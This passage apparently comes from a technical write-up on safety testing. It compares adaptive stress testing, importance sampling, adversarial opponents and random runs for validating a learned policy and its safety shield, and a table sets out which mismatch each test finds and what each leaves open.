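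Lee and colleagues describe importance sampling as more efficient than ordinary random sampling, but note that, unlike their adaptive stress testing, it does not exploit the step-by-step structure of a run. Adaptive stress testing finds a likely failure without estimating the overall failure rate. Importance sampling estimates that rate but needs a good guess about which behaviour is dangerous. A tester can use adaptive stress testing to find the cut-in and importance sampling to measure how much risk it adds.

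### Which mismatch does each test find?

The table separates wrong probabilities from unmodelled behaviour, because a test that is good at finding one can be blind to the other.

| Test | Mismatch it can find | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs with training partners | Errors in how often those partners make common moves | Every other kind of partner, and rare moves |
| Adaptive stress testing | Unmodelled moves that the simulator allows, with a preference for likely ones | Moves the simulator excludes, and failures the search missed |
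| Opponents trained to win | Unmodelled reactions that exploit this policy or a learned shield | Whether a new or longer search would succeed |
| Random runs with unseen partners | Unmodelled behaviour that the training partners' shared habits had hidden | Kinds of partner that are missing from the sample |
| Importance sampling | The extra risk if a known behaviour is more common than the shield's model assumes | Behaviour missing from the simulation, and errors in the assumed real distribution |
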